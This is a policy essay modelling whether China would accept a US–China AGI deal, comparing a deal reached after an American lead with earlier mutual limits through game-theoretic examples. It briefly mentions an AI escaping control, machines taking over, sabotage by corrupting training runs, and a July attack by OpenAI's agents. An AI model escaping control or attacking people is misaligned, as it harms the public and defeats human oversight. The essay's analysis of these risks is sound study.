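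In his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon gives a military reason to think that losing might be tolerable. He argues that AGI is unlikely to let any country destroy a well-prepared nuclear force in one blow. The defender can hide its missiles, use decoys, move launchers at random and keep key systems off computer networks, and the attacker cannot rehearse the strike in real conditions. Even a near-perfect missile shield would leave the defender other ways to strike back, such as smuggled bombs or underwater drones released near a port. Fearon concludes that AGI would give its owner only limited power to coerce a nuclear state.

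Aschenbrenner expects the opposite. He imagines tiny drones finding and sabotaging the nuclear forces of a country that has fallen behind, and robot factories building thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. Nobody can test either prediction yet. If Fearon is right, China could stay second and keep its independence without negotiating.

China's surviving nuclear forces would also give the United States a reason to keep its promises, because China could still hurt it. So although Fearon's argument weakens the threat behind the offer, it might raise Beijing's trust in the offer. If losing is worth 20 but trust rises from 0.5 to 0.9, China again signs when its chance of winning is 20% or less.

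Losing might instead expose China to coercion, so that losing and being betrayed both count as −50. With no perceived danger and trust at 0.5, the threshold then rises from 0.20 to 0.30. China is more willing to sign because it fears what a victorious America might do. The effect would be larger if signing reliably protected China, but Beijing sees an even chance of being betrayed and ending up at −50 anyway.

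A growing American lead could therefore make a deal less likely, if it reduced Beijing's trust faster than it reduced China's chance of winning. A China with a 15% chance of winning and trust of 0.5 would sign, because the deal would be worth 20 and racing 15. If the lead grew until China had only a 5% chance, but trust fell to 0.1, the deal would be worth 4 and racing 5. China would then refuse, even though its position was worse. Supporters of the plan usually concentrate on lowering China's chance of winning, but it matters just as much whether Beijing would see the lead as decisive and believe the promises.

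### When fear of catastrophe helps

Fear of catastrophe only makes China more willing to sign if the deal reduces the danger. If China sees a 10% risk of catastrophe with or without a deal, its threshold stays at 0.20, the same as if it saw no risk. The expected losses from catastrophe are equal in both cases, so they cancel out.

In the model by Abraham and colleagues, both countries bear the cost of a catastrophe if either one accelerates. A Chinese government that feared a catastrophe would have little safety reason to accept a deal in which China stops and the United States races on alone, because American systems could still cause one. The deal would help somewhat if the United States slowed down once it had no rival behind it, but Beijing would want a binding promise that it would, which neither of the 2024 plans includes.

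Strong fear on both sides would make a deal possible much earlier. If a deal would cut the risk from 30% under racing to 5%, China would sign even with a 63% chance of winning, so it would also sign with a 50% chance. At 50%, and with the same 5% risk under the deal, China would sign if it thought racing carried a risk of at least 24%. An American government with the same values and beliefs would reach the same conclusion. Anyone who expects shared fear to produce the later deal has to explain why the two countries should wait until one has a decisive lead.

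Abraham and colleagues reach a related result with a different set-up. In their model, exactly one of two countries develops AGI, and each must choose between a normal pace and a faster one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The first country to get there receives A and the second receives a smaller amount, B. If either hurries, both pay a cost c. Let x be the chance that a country keeping to the normal pace wins against one that hurries. Hurrying pays, whatever the other country does, when

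(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25. Both countries will hurry unless they put the shared harm at 20 or more. If the winner's technology spreads so widely that the second country gets 40, that threshold falls to 15. The prospect of sharing AI's benefits can therefore reduce the pressure to race. Amodei's entente would increase that pressure on its adversaries by withholding the benefits until they give in.

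If c is high enough, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable in their model, so each government will still hurry if it expects the other to. Their paper therefore puts great weight on shared knowledge of the danger and on ways for each country to verify what the other is doing. Root extends his own model of the race to include cumulative risks and also finds that these could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation.

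### What changes if the United States pauses too

An American pause would make a deal safer, but it would also give China a better chance of winning if it cheated. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, models this problem with four possible outcomes. Its formulas give the point at which each country would rather pause alongside the other than race against it, assuming that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe.

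Suppose that the winner takes everything, that both sides are fairly sure superintelligence is possible, and that the leader would win 88% of the time if both behaved alike. By these formulas, the laggard pauses only if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 3.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. In an even race, that threshold is about 1.6 for both countries. A large lead therefore makes the laggard less willing to pause. Its chance of winning rises from 12% if both pause to about 38% if it races while the leader waits.

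A laggard that expects a share of the benefits needs less of this fear to pause. If the loser kept 30% of the value of a safe victory, the laggard's figure would fall from 3.6 to about 2.2. If the loser kept almost 80%, the laggard would pause even if a catastrophe did it no harm beyond the loss of the prize. In principle, then, the United States could persuade a government that didn't care about catastrophe to pause, but under these assumptions it would have to offer far more than the modest share of peaceful benefits that the 2024 essays seem to have in mind.

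If the United States keeps building AI, China has little hope of catching up, but the deal does little to protect it from an American accident. An American pause would protect China but also give it a chance to catch up.

### Signing the deal and keeping it

China could sign the deal because it prefers the deal to an open race, and then break it because it would rather run a secret programme while the United States believes China has stopped.

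Suppose the deal is worth 20 to Beijing, an undetected breakout is worth 100, and being caught is worth 0. If the United States detects a breakout with probability d, cheating is worth (1 − d) × 100. A government indifferent to safety complies only if that is no more than 20, so detection has to be at least 80% likely.

Suppose Beijing sees a 30% chance that its own breakout would end in catastrophe, worth −100. An undetected breakout is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100, or 40, and a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter China from trying. This fear discourages a breakout even if the deal does nothing about American accidents, because the danger comes from China's own programme. Concern about safety can therefore matter more to whether China keeps the deal than to whether it signs.

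Weak detection could even make Beijing more eager to sign. If China has a 10% chance of winning an open race and a 50% chance of escaping detection, then for a government indifferent to safety, racing is worth 10, complying is worth 20, and signing and cheating is worth 50. A quick Chinese signature would therefore be poor evidence that the plan had worked.

Some Americans think Beijing already treats agreements this way. NIPP (2026), a defence policy institute, claims that China accepts the benefits of trade agreements and uses its national power to stop others from enforcing its obligations. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that there was optimism around a meeting between Obama and Xi that China might agree to give up hacking for commercial gain, and that he hears less of that optimism today. Supporters of the later deal can reply that winning the AI race would give the United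 States far more power to punish cheating, but the United States would still have to detect it.

An American lead would make cheating less attractive by lowering the chance that a secret project would win. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes Plan A, an agreement in which the United States and China would avoid a race to superintelligence and later pause together. According to a passage that a reader quoted on the group's blog, the group thinks a secret project under Plan A would have less than a 10% chance of winning, so it would not be worth starting. In the simple model, that chance would make a secret project worth less than 10 to Beijing, compared with 20 for complying.

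The reader objected that slowing America down could be a goal in itself, so signing would help China even if its secret project failed. This is a good objection if China would lose only what it put into the project, but a weaker one if getting caught would also end its access to the shared benefits and restart a race in which it was far behind.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives conditions for entering and keeping an agreement. In the paper's game, a leader proposes a level of monitoring and a follower accepts or refuses. If the follower accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then decides whether to pause or advance in secret. A government that discovers cheating in time can restart its own programme, which returns both countries to the race. In the main example, a country's payoff is 2.5 if both cooperate, before paying for monitoring, 3.2 if it cheats successfully,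 and 1.0 in an open race.

In that example, a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. The threshold is much lower than 80% because cooperation is worth almost as much as a successful breakout. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. That might be acceptable to someone who wants cheating to be not worth the risk, but much less so to someone who thinks a single secret superintelligence could kill everyone.

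The governments in Gan's model also care about catastrophe. Each gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, and 0.9 of that comes from lower risk. Under his formulas, a follower that sees no risk gains only 0.6, the money it saves by not racing, and the detection rate needed to deter it rises to 70%. Monitoring strict enough to reach that rate would cost it about 2.7, so it would refuse to sign. The United States could pay for the monitoring or add benefits to the deal, but it would have to cover most of the difference between that cost and the follower's gain.

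Detection must also come early enough for the United States to respond. In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had paused. Both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so after two years the follower would need only 5.7 months. After about 19 months, the monitoring needed to deter the follower becomes too expensive for both countries to accept. A follower that started six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, even at the start of the pause.

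These results support Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead makes an agreement more stable. They also suggest that the lead would have to include computing power, and that China's supply of chips would have to stay limited for as long as the deal lasted. A country that stopped training frontier models but kept building data centres could break out faster every year.

A threat to restart the race works only if Beijing believes it. In Gan's game, restarting makes sense if the power regained outweighs the development costs and the added risk of catastrophe, so an American government that was very afraid of AI might prefer to do nothing. A winning United States would therefore be better off with penalties that didn't require it to race, such as ending the shared benefits or cutting off chip supplies.

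China could also leave the deal openly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (2025)* models a defection that restarts the race. The first country to defect becomes somewhat more likely to win, but both countries lose the agreement's reduction in risk. A government that doesn't care about catastrophe wouldn't care about the added risk, so the deal has to make the defector's head start as small as possible. Inspections alone might not be enough, because a country that kept its computing power could quit suddenly.

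The timing of the benefits matters too. In repeated bargaining, a country may keep its word because it expects to be punished later for breaking it. Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI might arrive first and end the game. Suppose racing would bring a country a net gain of 10 points when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint has to bring the country just over 1 point more per round than racing in the meantime. If the chance is 50%, it has to bring more than 10 points more. Medicines and other benefits could therefore be enough to sustain the deal while superintelligence seemed distant, but too small once it came within reach.

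Even a deal designed to remove these temptations might not last. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* criticises Plan A for treating a shared interest as a bargain that each side would have reason to keep. It cites Plan A's own estimate of a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Unlike the deal Aschenbrenner proposed, Plan A doesn't wait for one side to win. But his deal would have to last at least as long, with a government that may have signed only because it was losing.

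### What the model leaves out

The acceptance model treats China as one decision-maker with fixed values, but party leaders, generals and technology companies could judge the same deal very differently. A leader who expected to lose his position for accepting American terms might refuse a deal that was good for the country. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their model and mention that America's four-year presidential cycle can set short-term interests against long-term ones. A Chinese government would have to consider whether the next president would keep the last one's promises, which the model represents with a single number, q.

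The values could also change during negotiations. A new weapon could make winning more valuable, while a frightening accident could make both sides see racing as riskier. Neither government would know the other's values, and China might pretend to be more confident than it was to get better terms. The thresholds are therefore useful for comparing cases, but they do not measure how likely China actually is to accept a deal.

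The value of the deal, D, is perhaps the hardest number to estimate. It is everything China would get, including the medicines, the trade and the promise of noninterference, minus what China's leaders think they would lose by giving up the frontier for good. Someone who believes that Beijing would do almost anything to avoid permanent second place would set D close to zero or below it. China would then refuse even with no chance of winning, unless it feared what would happen to it without a deal.

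## The view that China would refuse any deal that keeps it second

Some people expect China to refuse the later deal whatever it thinks about safety. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib believe that China will not accept permanent second place. In October 2026, they urged Washington to seek a slowdown that binds both countries, and to be ready to threaten China with "throttling" to get one.

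China might refuse a deal that keeps it second out of national pride, but it would also have a security reason. A country that gives up frontier AI has to trust whoever keeps it, and China would have to trust its main rival.

### Throttling in exchange for pacing

In their subtitle, Goldstein and Salib propose to "trade throttling for pacing". On the natural reading, throttling means holding back Chinese AI by restricting what it runs on, above all computing power. Washington would threaten to do this unless China agreed to slow down alongside the United States, and would drop the threat if China agreed.

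The United States already has ways to slow China's AI development. A Commerce Department rule of November 2026 caps the computing power that Chinese firms can rent from data centres overseas. According to ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, these rentals supply about two-fifths of China's AI computing power. Washington could also stop sales of chipmaking machines to China. ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls* cites a think tank's projection that if these exports stopped now, China might be making about one-hundredth as many AI chips as the United States by the mid-2030s.

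Amodei's entente would use the same tools to win the race, while Goldstein and Salib would threaten to use them to get a deal that doesn't require anyone to lose. The threat works only if complying removes it, because Beijing would gain nothing by slowing down if Washington restricted its chips anyway. Amodei's request in November for coordination on safety would leave the export controls in place, so it gives Washington less to trade. Jiang Tianjiao, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, said in a report carried by NDTV that if the United States wants cooperation on AI, China would like it to remove "containment measures" such as export controls.

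The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research institute, rejects any deal in which Washington eases chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. One reason to agree is that China would still have the chips if it later broke those commitments. Goldstein and Salib's proposal is less vulnerable to this objection, because holding back a new restriction doesn't hand China anything.

It is also unclear how much China minds being throttled. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) claims that China doesn't want the chips the Trump administration has agreed to sell it. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* says China already depends on American chips and cites the smuggling as evidence. Both could be partly right, since Chinese companies want the best chips today, while their government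 wants them eventually not to need American ones. Throttling would then hurt China, but it would also confirm the government's belief that the country must supply itself. Sun's *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (2026) argues that tighter controls strengthen China's AI drive by deepening the dependence that motivates it.

Throttling could also help enforce a deal, because Washington could impose the restrictions if it caught China cheating. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the founders of Gladstone AI, want the United States to prepare its enforcement tools before any deal. But Jeremie Harris told the podcast host Liron Shapira, in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that nobody yet has the technology to verify with confidence that China has stopped. Until someone does, Washington might not know when to carry out its threat. Throttling would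 also enforce only China's half of the bargain, so China would need its own way to punish the United States for cheating.

### Equal rules that keep China second

A deal can treat both countries alike and still keep China second. If both accept the same speed limit and China is a year behind when they sign, it will stay a year behind for as long as the limit lasts. A ceiling would let China catch up, because American labs would have to stop there while Chinese labs kept advancing towards it. So if Goldstein and Salib are right about what China would refuse, a mutual deal needs either a ceiling or a higher speed limit for China, and it would be hard to win support for either in Washington.

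Letting China catch up would also make the deal harder to police because, as Gan points out, there is less time to respond to a secret advance by a rival at the same level. Cheaper monitoring would help. In his main example, halving its cost keeps the agreement in both countries' interest for almost 32 months instead of about 19, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start.

The two countries could also share the lead. Goldstein and Salib (2025) proposed in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that both governments back a single lab, which would be the best in the world. Neither country would then come second, but each would have to give its rival access to its most sensitive project.

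### A promise the winner could break

In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), James Fearon asked why governments fight when a settlement would leave both of them better off. War is destructive, so two states could in principle divide whatever they are disputing according to their strength and avoid the damage. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, summarises Fearon's two main explanations. One is that each state knows more than its rivals about its own strength and resolve, and has reason to mislead them. The other is the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it once it has grown stronger. Delaney thinks both, especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of war before one state gets superintelligence.

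A deal that suits both countries can still fall through, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose everything they are competing over is worth 100, with 20 at stake before the American lead becomes irreversible and 80 afterwards. If China resists now, it can expect to get 40 but lose 10 by resisting, which leaves it 30. The United States would get 60 and also lose 10, which leaves it 50. A settlement that gave China 35 and the United States 65 would be better for both.

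But once the lead is irreversible, China can no longer resist, so it will get only as much of the remaining 80 as Washington chooses to give it. Washington could show good faith by giving China a share early. Even the whole 20, though, is less than the 30 China could get by resisting, so part of the offer has to be a promise. If Washington gives China 10 now and promises 25 later, China should accept only if it is at least 80% sure that Washington will keep the promise.

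In Aschenbrenner's plan, China faces this choice when an American victory becomes clear. Its leaders can see that they are losing, but they can still do serious damage. They have to consider what would happen if a later president broke the promises in Washington's offer. If the United States had by then become as strong as Aschenbrenner expects, China could do very little about it. A lead that gives the United States more power therefore makes it harder for China to rely on an American promise, and gives China more reason to act before the lead is complete.

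This problem remains even if the president who makes the offer intends to keep it and Chinese leaders believe him. He cannot bind his successors or guarantee that the United States will want the same things in twenty years.

A slower pace of AI development would also make an American promise more believable, apart from any gain in safety. If the balance of power shifts slowly, the United States can deliver what it promised in stages, and China can stop cooperating as soon as a stage is missed, while it still has some leverage. If AI research speeds up so much that China's leverage disappears within months, there is no time for this. That is a reason to prefer a mutual slowdown of the kind Goldstein and Salib want to waiting until the United States has won.

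### What China could do instead of signing

These numbers are based on the assumption that China would lose fairly little by resisting. If it would lose 40 instead of 10, resistance would be worth nothing, and China would do better to take almost any offer. Whether China would refuse a deal therefore depends heavily on which forms of resistance it has and how much it would lose by using each.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that rivals would sabotage any country's bid for AI dominance. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A worried state could begin by spying on a rival's project and secretly corrupting its training runs. If that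 failed, it could attack the power supply or the data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to discourage countries from trying to dominate. If they are right, the United States would have trouble getting the lead that the later deal depends on.

Sabotage might not work so well. China would have to notice the American breakthrough in time, which is difficult if it comes from a better algorithm rather than a larger data centre. Destroying a data centre does not destroy a model that has already been copied elsewhere. An attack on American soil could also start a war, and China would lose more from a war than from coming second. Covert sabotage carries less risk of war, but it may delay the Americans by only a few weeks.

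The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* objects instead that deterrence will not stop states from racing. It argues that in a winner-takes-all contest, governments will accept a high risk of catastrophe because they see certain defeat and the loss of sovereignty as worse. This is a good reason to doubt that the threat of sabotage would hold the United States back, but not to doubt that China would carry out the threat. If the United States kept racing and China attacked, the result would be the kind of last-ditch attempt that Aschenbrenner wants his deal to prevent.

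China could also threaten war openly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which an American company, working with the government, builds an AI that can do almost all remote work. The United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips, and nobody has stolen the model. China fears that the Americans will use it to race ahead to superintelligence, so it threatens a war that could go nuclear. The two governments then sign an agreement under which China checks that American AI is advancing slowly. Inspectors work mostly in the United States because China has few chips, and China might also get money or access to older models.

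The paper offers this only as a story, and it depends on Washington believing that Beijing would risk nuclear war. But the story starts from much the same facts as Aschenbrenner's plan, an American breakthrough with China far behind, and ends with the United States doing most of the stopping. Taiwan would make such a threat easier to believe. Aschenbrenner notes that 2027 is both his rough date for AGI and the year by which some analysts think China could be ready to invade the island. He compares the situation to a Cold War in which most of the world's uranium lay in Berlin.

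Economic pressure is the one form of resistance China has already used successfully. China dominates the supply of rare earths, metals used in precision-guided missiles, drones and many other products. NDTV reports that Xi Jinping has used them to make Trump retreat from three-digit tariffs and to block a proposed rule that would have greatly increased the number of Chinese companies under American sanctions. In a 2025 truce, Beijing guaranteed supplies in return for lower tariffs. GZERO Media sees the same American caution in the November chip rule, which tightened controls but tried not to antagonise Beijing too much. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told NDTV that the American AI boom also relies on many data-centre components from China. China could slow the American build-out directly by withholding them.

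This record shows that Washington gives way when tariffs and sanctions are at stake. It is weaker evidence of what a president would do if he thought he was months from a decisive lead, because he might decide to put up with the shortages. China also loses some leverage each time it restricts rare earth exports, because American buyers then look harder for other suppliers.

Rare earths could, however, help a deal last. If China could still cut off supplies after signing, it could punish American cheating, which throttling doesn't let it do, and Washington would have a reason to keep its promises. But very advanced AI might find substitutes for rare earths or better ways to produce them, and China could then lose this protection when it most needed it.

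Finally, China could start a crash programme. Aschenbrenner expects the Party to make "extraordinary efforts" once it realises what falling behind would mean. If it stole American models and took less care than the Americans, it could get through the last stage of the race faster and overtake them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to once people generally accept that there is a race.

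China would find a crash programme difficult because it is short of chips. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power, although the best Chinese models are only about six months behind. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* attributes about half of China's present position to following closely behind American labs, and estimates that China would otherwise be 13 to 14 months behind. If an American project went secret before the decisive stage, China could find it much harder to follow. But Beijing could start a crash programme without attacking anyone, and could combine it with every other form of resistance. A hurried Chinese project would also endanger everybody, because it is one of the likelier ways for an AI to escape control.

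### Whether a large lead would make resistance hopeless

Supporters of the two-step plan can reply that China has these options only while the American lead is small. On this view, once the lead is big enough, sabotage will fail, threats of war will be empty, and China will take the best terms it can get. Noahpinion similarly argues in *America is still beating China in the AI race* that, given the Party's appetite for power, China is much more likely to cooperate on AI safety if American capabilities are comfortably ahead.

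Such a lead might well leave China unable to resist. But while the United States was building that lead, there would be a period in which China could see the danger and still respond. The reply holds only if the lead becomes decisive before China acts on its fear.

Washington could try to shorten that period by going faster, but it would give up some of the extra time for safety that was one of Aschenbrenner's main reasons for wanting a lead. It could protect its data centres and build missile defences in advance, but such projects take years, and Beijing would notice them. It could also hide how far ahead it was. This might prevent an attack, but China will only accept the deal if it knows that it has lost, so the United States would eventually have to reveal its lead, and Beijing might not believe it after the earlier concealment. Fearon's two explanations for war would then combine, because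 the secrecy that protects the lead also makes it harder to agree on terms.

Beijing might react too late, since a government that thinks rapid self-improvement by AI is a long way off has little reason to bomb a data centre. The plan could succeed if China stayed relaxed until the American lead was decisive and then immediately understood what had happened. That is possible, but it seems unlikely when China's rival publishes essays about how it intends to win. Beijing could also act years earlier, by using rare earths as leverage or stepping up its own AI programme.

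China may also never reach a point where resistance is hopeless. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI has no single threshold that makes a country all-powerful, and that competitors will copy whatever the leader builds. It notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. If AI is similar, China can expect to catch up, so it has less reason to panic about an American lead and less reason to give in to one.

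### Why a refusal would not prove indifference

China could be seriously worried about AI and still refuse a deal that kept it permanently second. Suppose Beijing counts catastrophe as −100, being permanently second as −50, and avoiding both as 0. Signing would remove the danger entirely but make second place certain, so it is worth −50. Beijing believes that racing carries a 25% risk of catastrophe and that, if there is none, China has an even chance of avoiding second place. Racing is then worth about −44 on average, so Beijing would refuse the deal. It would sign only if it put the risk of catastrophe above one in three.

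If China's chance of avoiding second place fell to one in ten, a risk of just over 9% would be enough to make it sign. This is the strongest argument for waiting until the lead is large, because a frightened government is more willing to give up the race when it has little hope of winning. As in the earlier model, though, fear would lead it to sign only if signing reduced the risk. If the United States kept building and the risk stayed the same, this government would refuse however frightened it was.

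Kendra Schaefer, a technology analyst, makes the same distinction in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. She thinks China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says China "will not relinquish its right to develop advanced technologies". It treats the July attack by OpenAI's agents as a reason for the two countries to cooperate, but also says that arms control language could be a cover for one-sided limits. The newspaper has an interest in sounding firm before negotiations, so the commentary is only weak evidence of what Beijing would finally accept.

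Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* describes a conversation in Beijing in which the American author brought up nuclear coordination between the superpowers after the Cuban Missile Crisis. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," his Chinese counterpart answered. The reply was about what happens to a country that makes agreements with the United States and then loses to it, not about whether AI is dangerous.

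For decades, China lived with having a few hundred nuclear warheads while the United States had thousands. But it could retaliate if attacked, and it was free to build more, as it has since done. China might therefore accept being behind in AI if it could still defend itself and catch up later. In that case, Goldstein and Salib could be right, and so could Noahpinion, because being temporarily behind but secure is very different from being permanently second. The deals imagined in 2024 would probably still fail, because they would require China to stop trying to catch up and to face a much stronger military power.

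A refusal would therefore reveal little about how Beijing sees catastrophic AI risk. Suppose an American official thinks China is equally likely to be indifferent to that risk or afraid of it. He expects an indifferent China to refuse permanent second place 95% of the time, and a frightened China to refuse it 85% of the time. After a refusal, he should put the chance of indifference at only about 53%. An offer to stop on equal terms would be a better test. If he expects an indifferent China to refuse that offer 90% of the time and a frightened one 40%, a refusal should raise his estimate of indifference to about 69%. But to run this test before racing, the United States would have to be willing to stop too.

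## The view that an agreement should come before a decisive lead

Max Tegmark and several American research groups want Washington to seek an agreement now, while neither country has a decisive lead. They reason that if Beijing can accept restraint at all, it has more to gain from doing so during a race that could kill everyone than after it has lost. Their proposals range from an emergency hotline to a halt on uncontrollable AI in both countries, and some ask much less of the United States than others.

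### Tegmark's suicide race

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, also titled *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) quotes Amodei's strategy and takes "scaling quickly" to mean racing to build AGI. He argues that an American race would virtually guarantee a Chinese one and that both sides would cut corners on safety to win.

The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. Tegmark calls the race to AGI a suicide race instead, because both sides lose massively if either builds AGI, so that "the only winners will be machines". Losing to a rival that can control its AGI would be better than losing the planet to an AGI that nobody can control. His argument depends on the claim that AGI will arrive before anyone knows how to control it. He says that companies spend far less on control than on capability, and that most safety work trains models to avoid saying bad things rather than to avoid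 having bad goals. He also doubts that any company has a secret plan for control, because a company with such a plan would be better off sharing it.

He then addresses people who doubt that machines could take over and a small group who would welcome a takeover as the next stage of evolution. He predicts an "eternal 1984" with a non-human Big Brother, in contrast to Amodei's "eternal 1991".

His alternative is to develop "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals, as fast as possible. Each country would set safety standards for AI as it already does for drugs and aircraft. Companies could not sell AGI, or even develop its riskiest forms, until they could give a numerical guarantee of safety. He mentions the standard for jet engines, a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour. Once the United States and China had each adopted such standards out of self-interest,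 they would have reason to harmonise them and jointly press all other countries to follow them.

A commenter under the post asked what would make Tegmark give up on cooperation and support the entente, and whether compelling evidence that China's leaders wanted AGI as fast as possible would do so. Tegmark named no evidence that would change his mind. He replied that both countries have a reason to hold back even without an agreement, because neither the Communist Party nor Washington has an interest in losing power to a machine, even one built by a company in its own country. He thinks leaders in both countries haven't acted on that interest because they don't yet understand the danger, which he blames on a well-funded disinformation campaign.

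This reply leaves out the possibility that a government understands the argument and disagrees with it. Chinese leaders might believe that their engineers can control AGI and build it for that reason, without being ignorant or indifferent. In that case, American restraint would protect nobody unless it changed what China did.

Whether the United States should race depends heavily on China's response, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Count a safe American victory as 100, a safe Chinese victory as 20 and a catastrophe as 0. If China builds AGI alone with a 50% risk of catastrophe, staying out is worth 10 to the United States. If the United States races, with an 80% chance of coming first but a 70% risk of catastrophe, racing is worth about 25. Staying out would be the better choice only if racing pushed the risk above 88%. Someone as pessimistic about control as Tegmark may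 think the risk is that high, but Amodei and Aschenbrenner don't. If American restraint led China to hold back too, the comparison would change completely, because nobody would build the dangerous system.

### More limited proposals

In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) proposed that the United States compete with China and make deals with it at the same time. They predicted that China would eventually have very powerful AI whatever Washington did. Export controls delay this, but a tenfold increase in computing power brings much less than a tenfold improvement in performance, so the United States can't count on its extra chips forever. If both countries will have dangerous systems, each needs the other's to be safe. They wanted talks to start before Beijing fully mobilised its industry for AI, and thought Trump might be well placed to hold them because he cares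 more about bargains than about a liberal world order.

Employees of the leading AI companies were more cautious in their "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace the frontier, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The letter had 1,224 signatures a day after its release, according to the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which reproduces the text. Fortune (2026) describes the wording as careful and slightly vague. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause.

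The signatories went to the government because they think no company can safely slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both do better by cooperating, but each gains by betraying the other. By one count in thezvi's post, the signatories made up about 4% of the staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI lab, and a larger share of the senior researchers. They know how much pressure American labs are under, but their letter is not evidence of what Chinese labs or officials would accept.

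*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the left-leaning think tank the Center for American Progress, lists goals for the official dialogue planned for that September. The Center argues that the two governments need self-interest rather than trust. An AI that ran out of control and caused chaos across China would threaten the Communist Party's rule, and the Center thinks the Party probably sees a hurried American lab as the most likely source of such an AI. If so, Beijing has a selfish reason to want rules for OpenAI and Anthropic.

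The Institute for Progress (IFP), another think tank, focuses on preparing for an agreement that governments may never need. It doesn't think the automation of AI research justifies a slowdown yet. It wants experts to decide in advance which kinds of automated research would be too dangerous, so companies could move people and chips to safer work once they crossed a threshold.

| Proposal | Asked of China | Asked of the United States |
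|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | National safety standards that rule out uncontrollable AGI | The same, even without an agreement |
| Brundage and Werner | Guardrails against catastrophic harm, which the other side can verify | The same, and reassurance that it won't use AI to undermine the Party |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nothing directly | Support for developing the tools to pace AI, but no slowdown yet |
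| Center for American Progress | A hotline, a shared definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group, open publication of safety research and a joint presidential statement | The same |
| IFP | Common guidelines for automated AI research and talks on how to verify them | The same, while it tightens chip controls to extend its lead |

Of these proposals, only Tegmark's would immediately stop anyone from building more capable AI. The Center's five goals make the same demands of both countries but would slow neither down. The Center would even accept one-sided publication of safety research, since safer Chinese models would benefit Americans too.

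IFP's plan treats the two countries least equally. IFP estimates the American lead at about eight months and thinks that tighter chip controls and measures against distillation could at best extend it to more than two years. A longer lead would give American companies more time for safety and Washington more leverage in negotiations. But a Chinese negotiator could object that the United States wanted to inspect China's data centres while keeping chips out of them.

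The US government has shown that it can restrain its own companies without a deal with China. Fortune reports that in 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to split its GPT-5.6 model into restricted tiers. According to the Center for American Progress, the government exempted Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from its release framework. The restrictions on US companies give some support to Tegmark's belief that governments will adopt safety rules out of self-interest. But they applied to releasing models, so the companies could still build more capable ones in private.

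### What equal limits would give China

The worried Chinese government in the earlier example refused permanent second place, but it could still accept equal limits. It valued a catastrophe at −100 and second place at −50. It thought a race carried a 25% risk of catastrophe and, if there was no catastrophe, an even chance of avoiding second place. The table compares its choices with those of a government that has the same ambitions but gives catastrophe no weight.

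| Choice | Worried government | Indifferent government |
|---|---|---|
| Race on | −44 | −25 |
| Later deal, while the United States keeps building and the risk stays at 25% | −63 | −50 |
| Equal limits that cut the risk to 5% and leave China's chances of avoiding second place unchanged | −29 | −25 |

Both governments would rather race than sign the later deal, because that deal would guarantee them second place. The worried government prefers equal limits to racing, because they remove most of the danger without requiring it to give up the frontier permanently. The indifferent government would gain only the money that equal limits save it by ending the race.

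A common speed limit would keep China behind for as long as it lasted, so it might lower China's chance of avoiding second place. In this example, the worried government would still sign if that chance fell from 50% to 20%. It could accept being behind for some years, provided the agreement didn't make that permanent.

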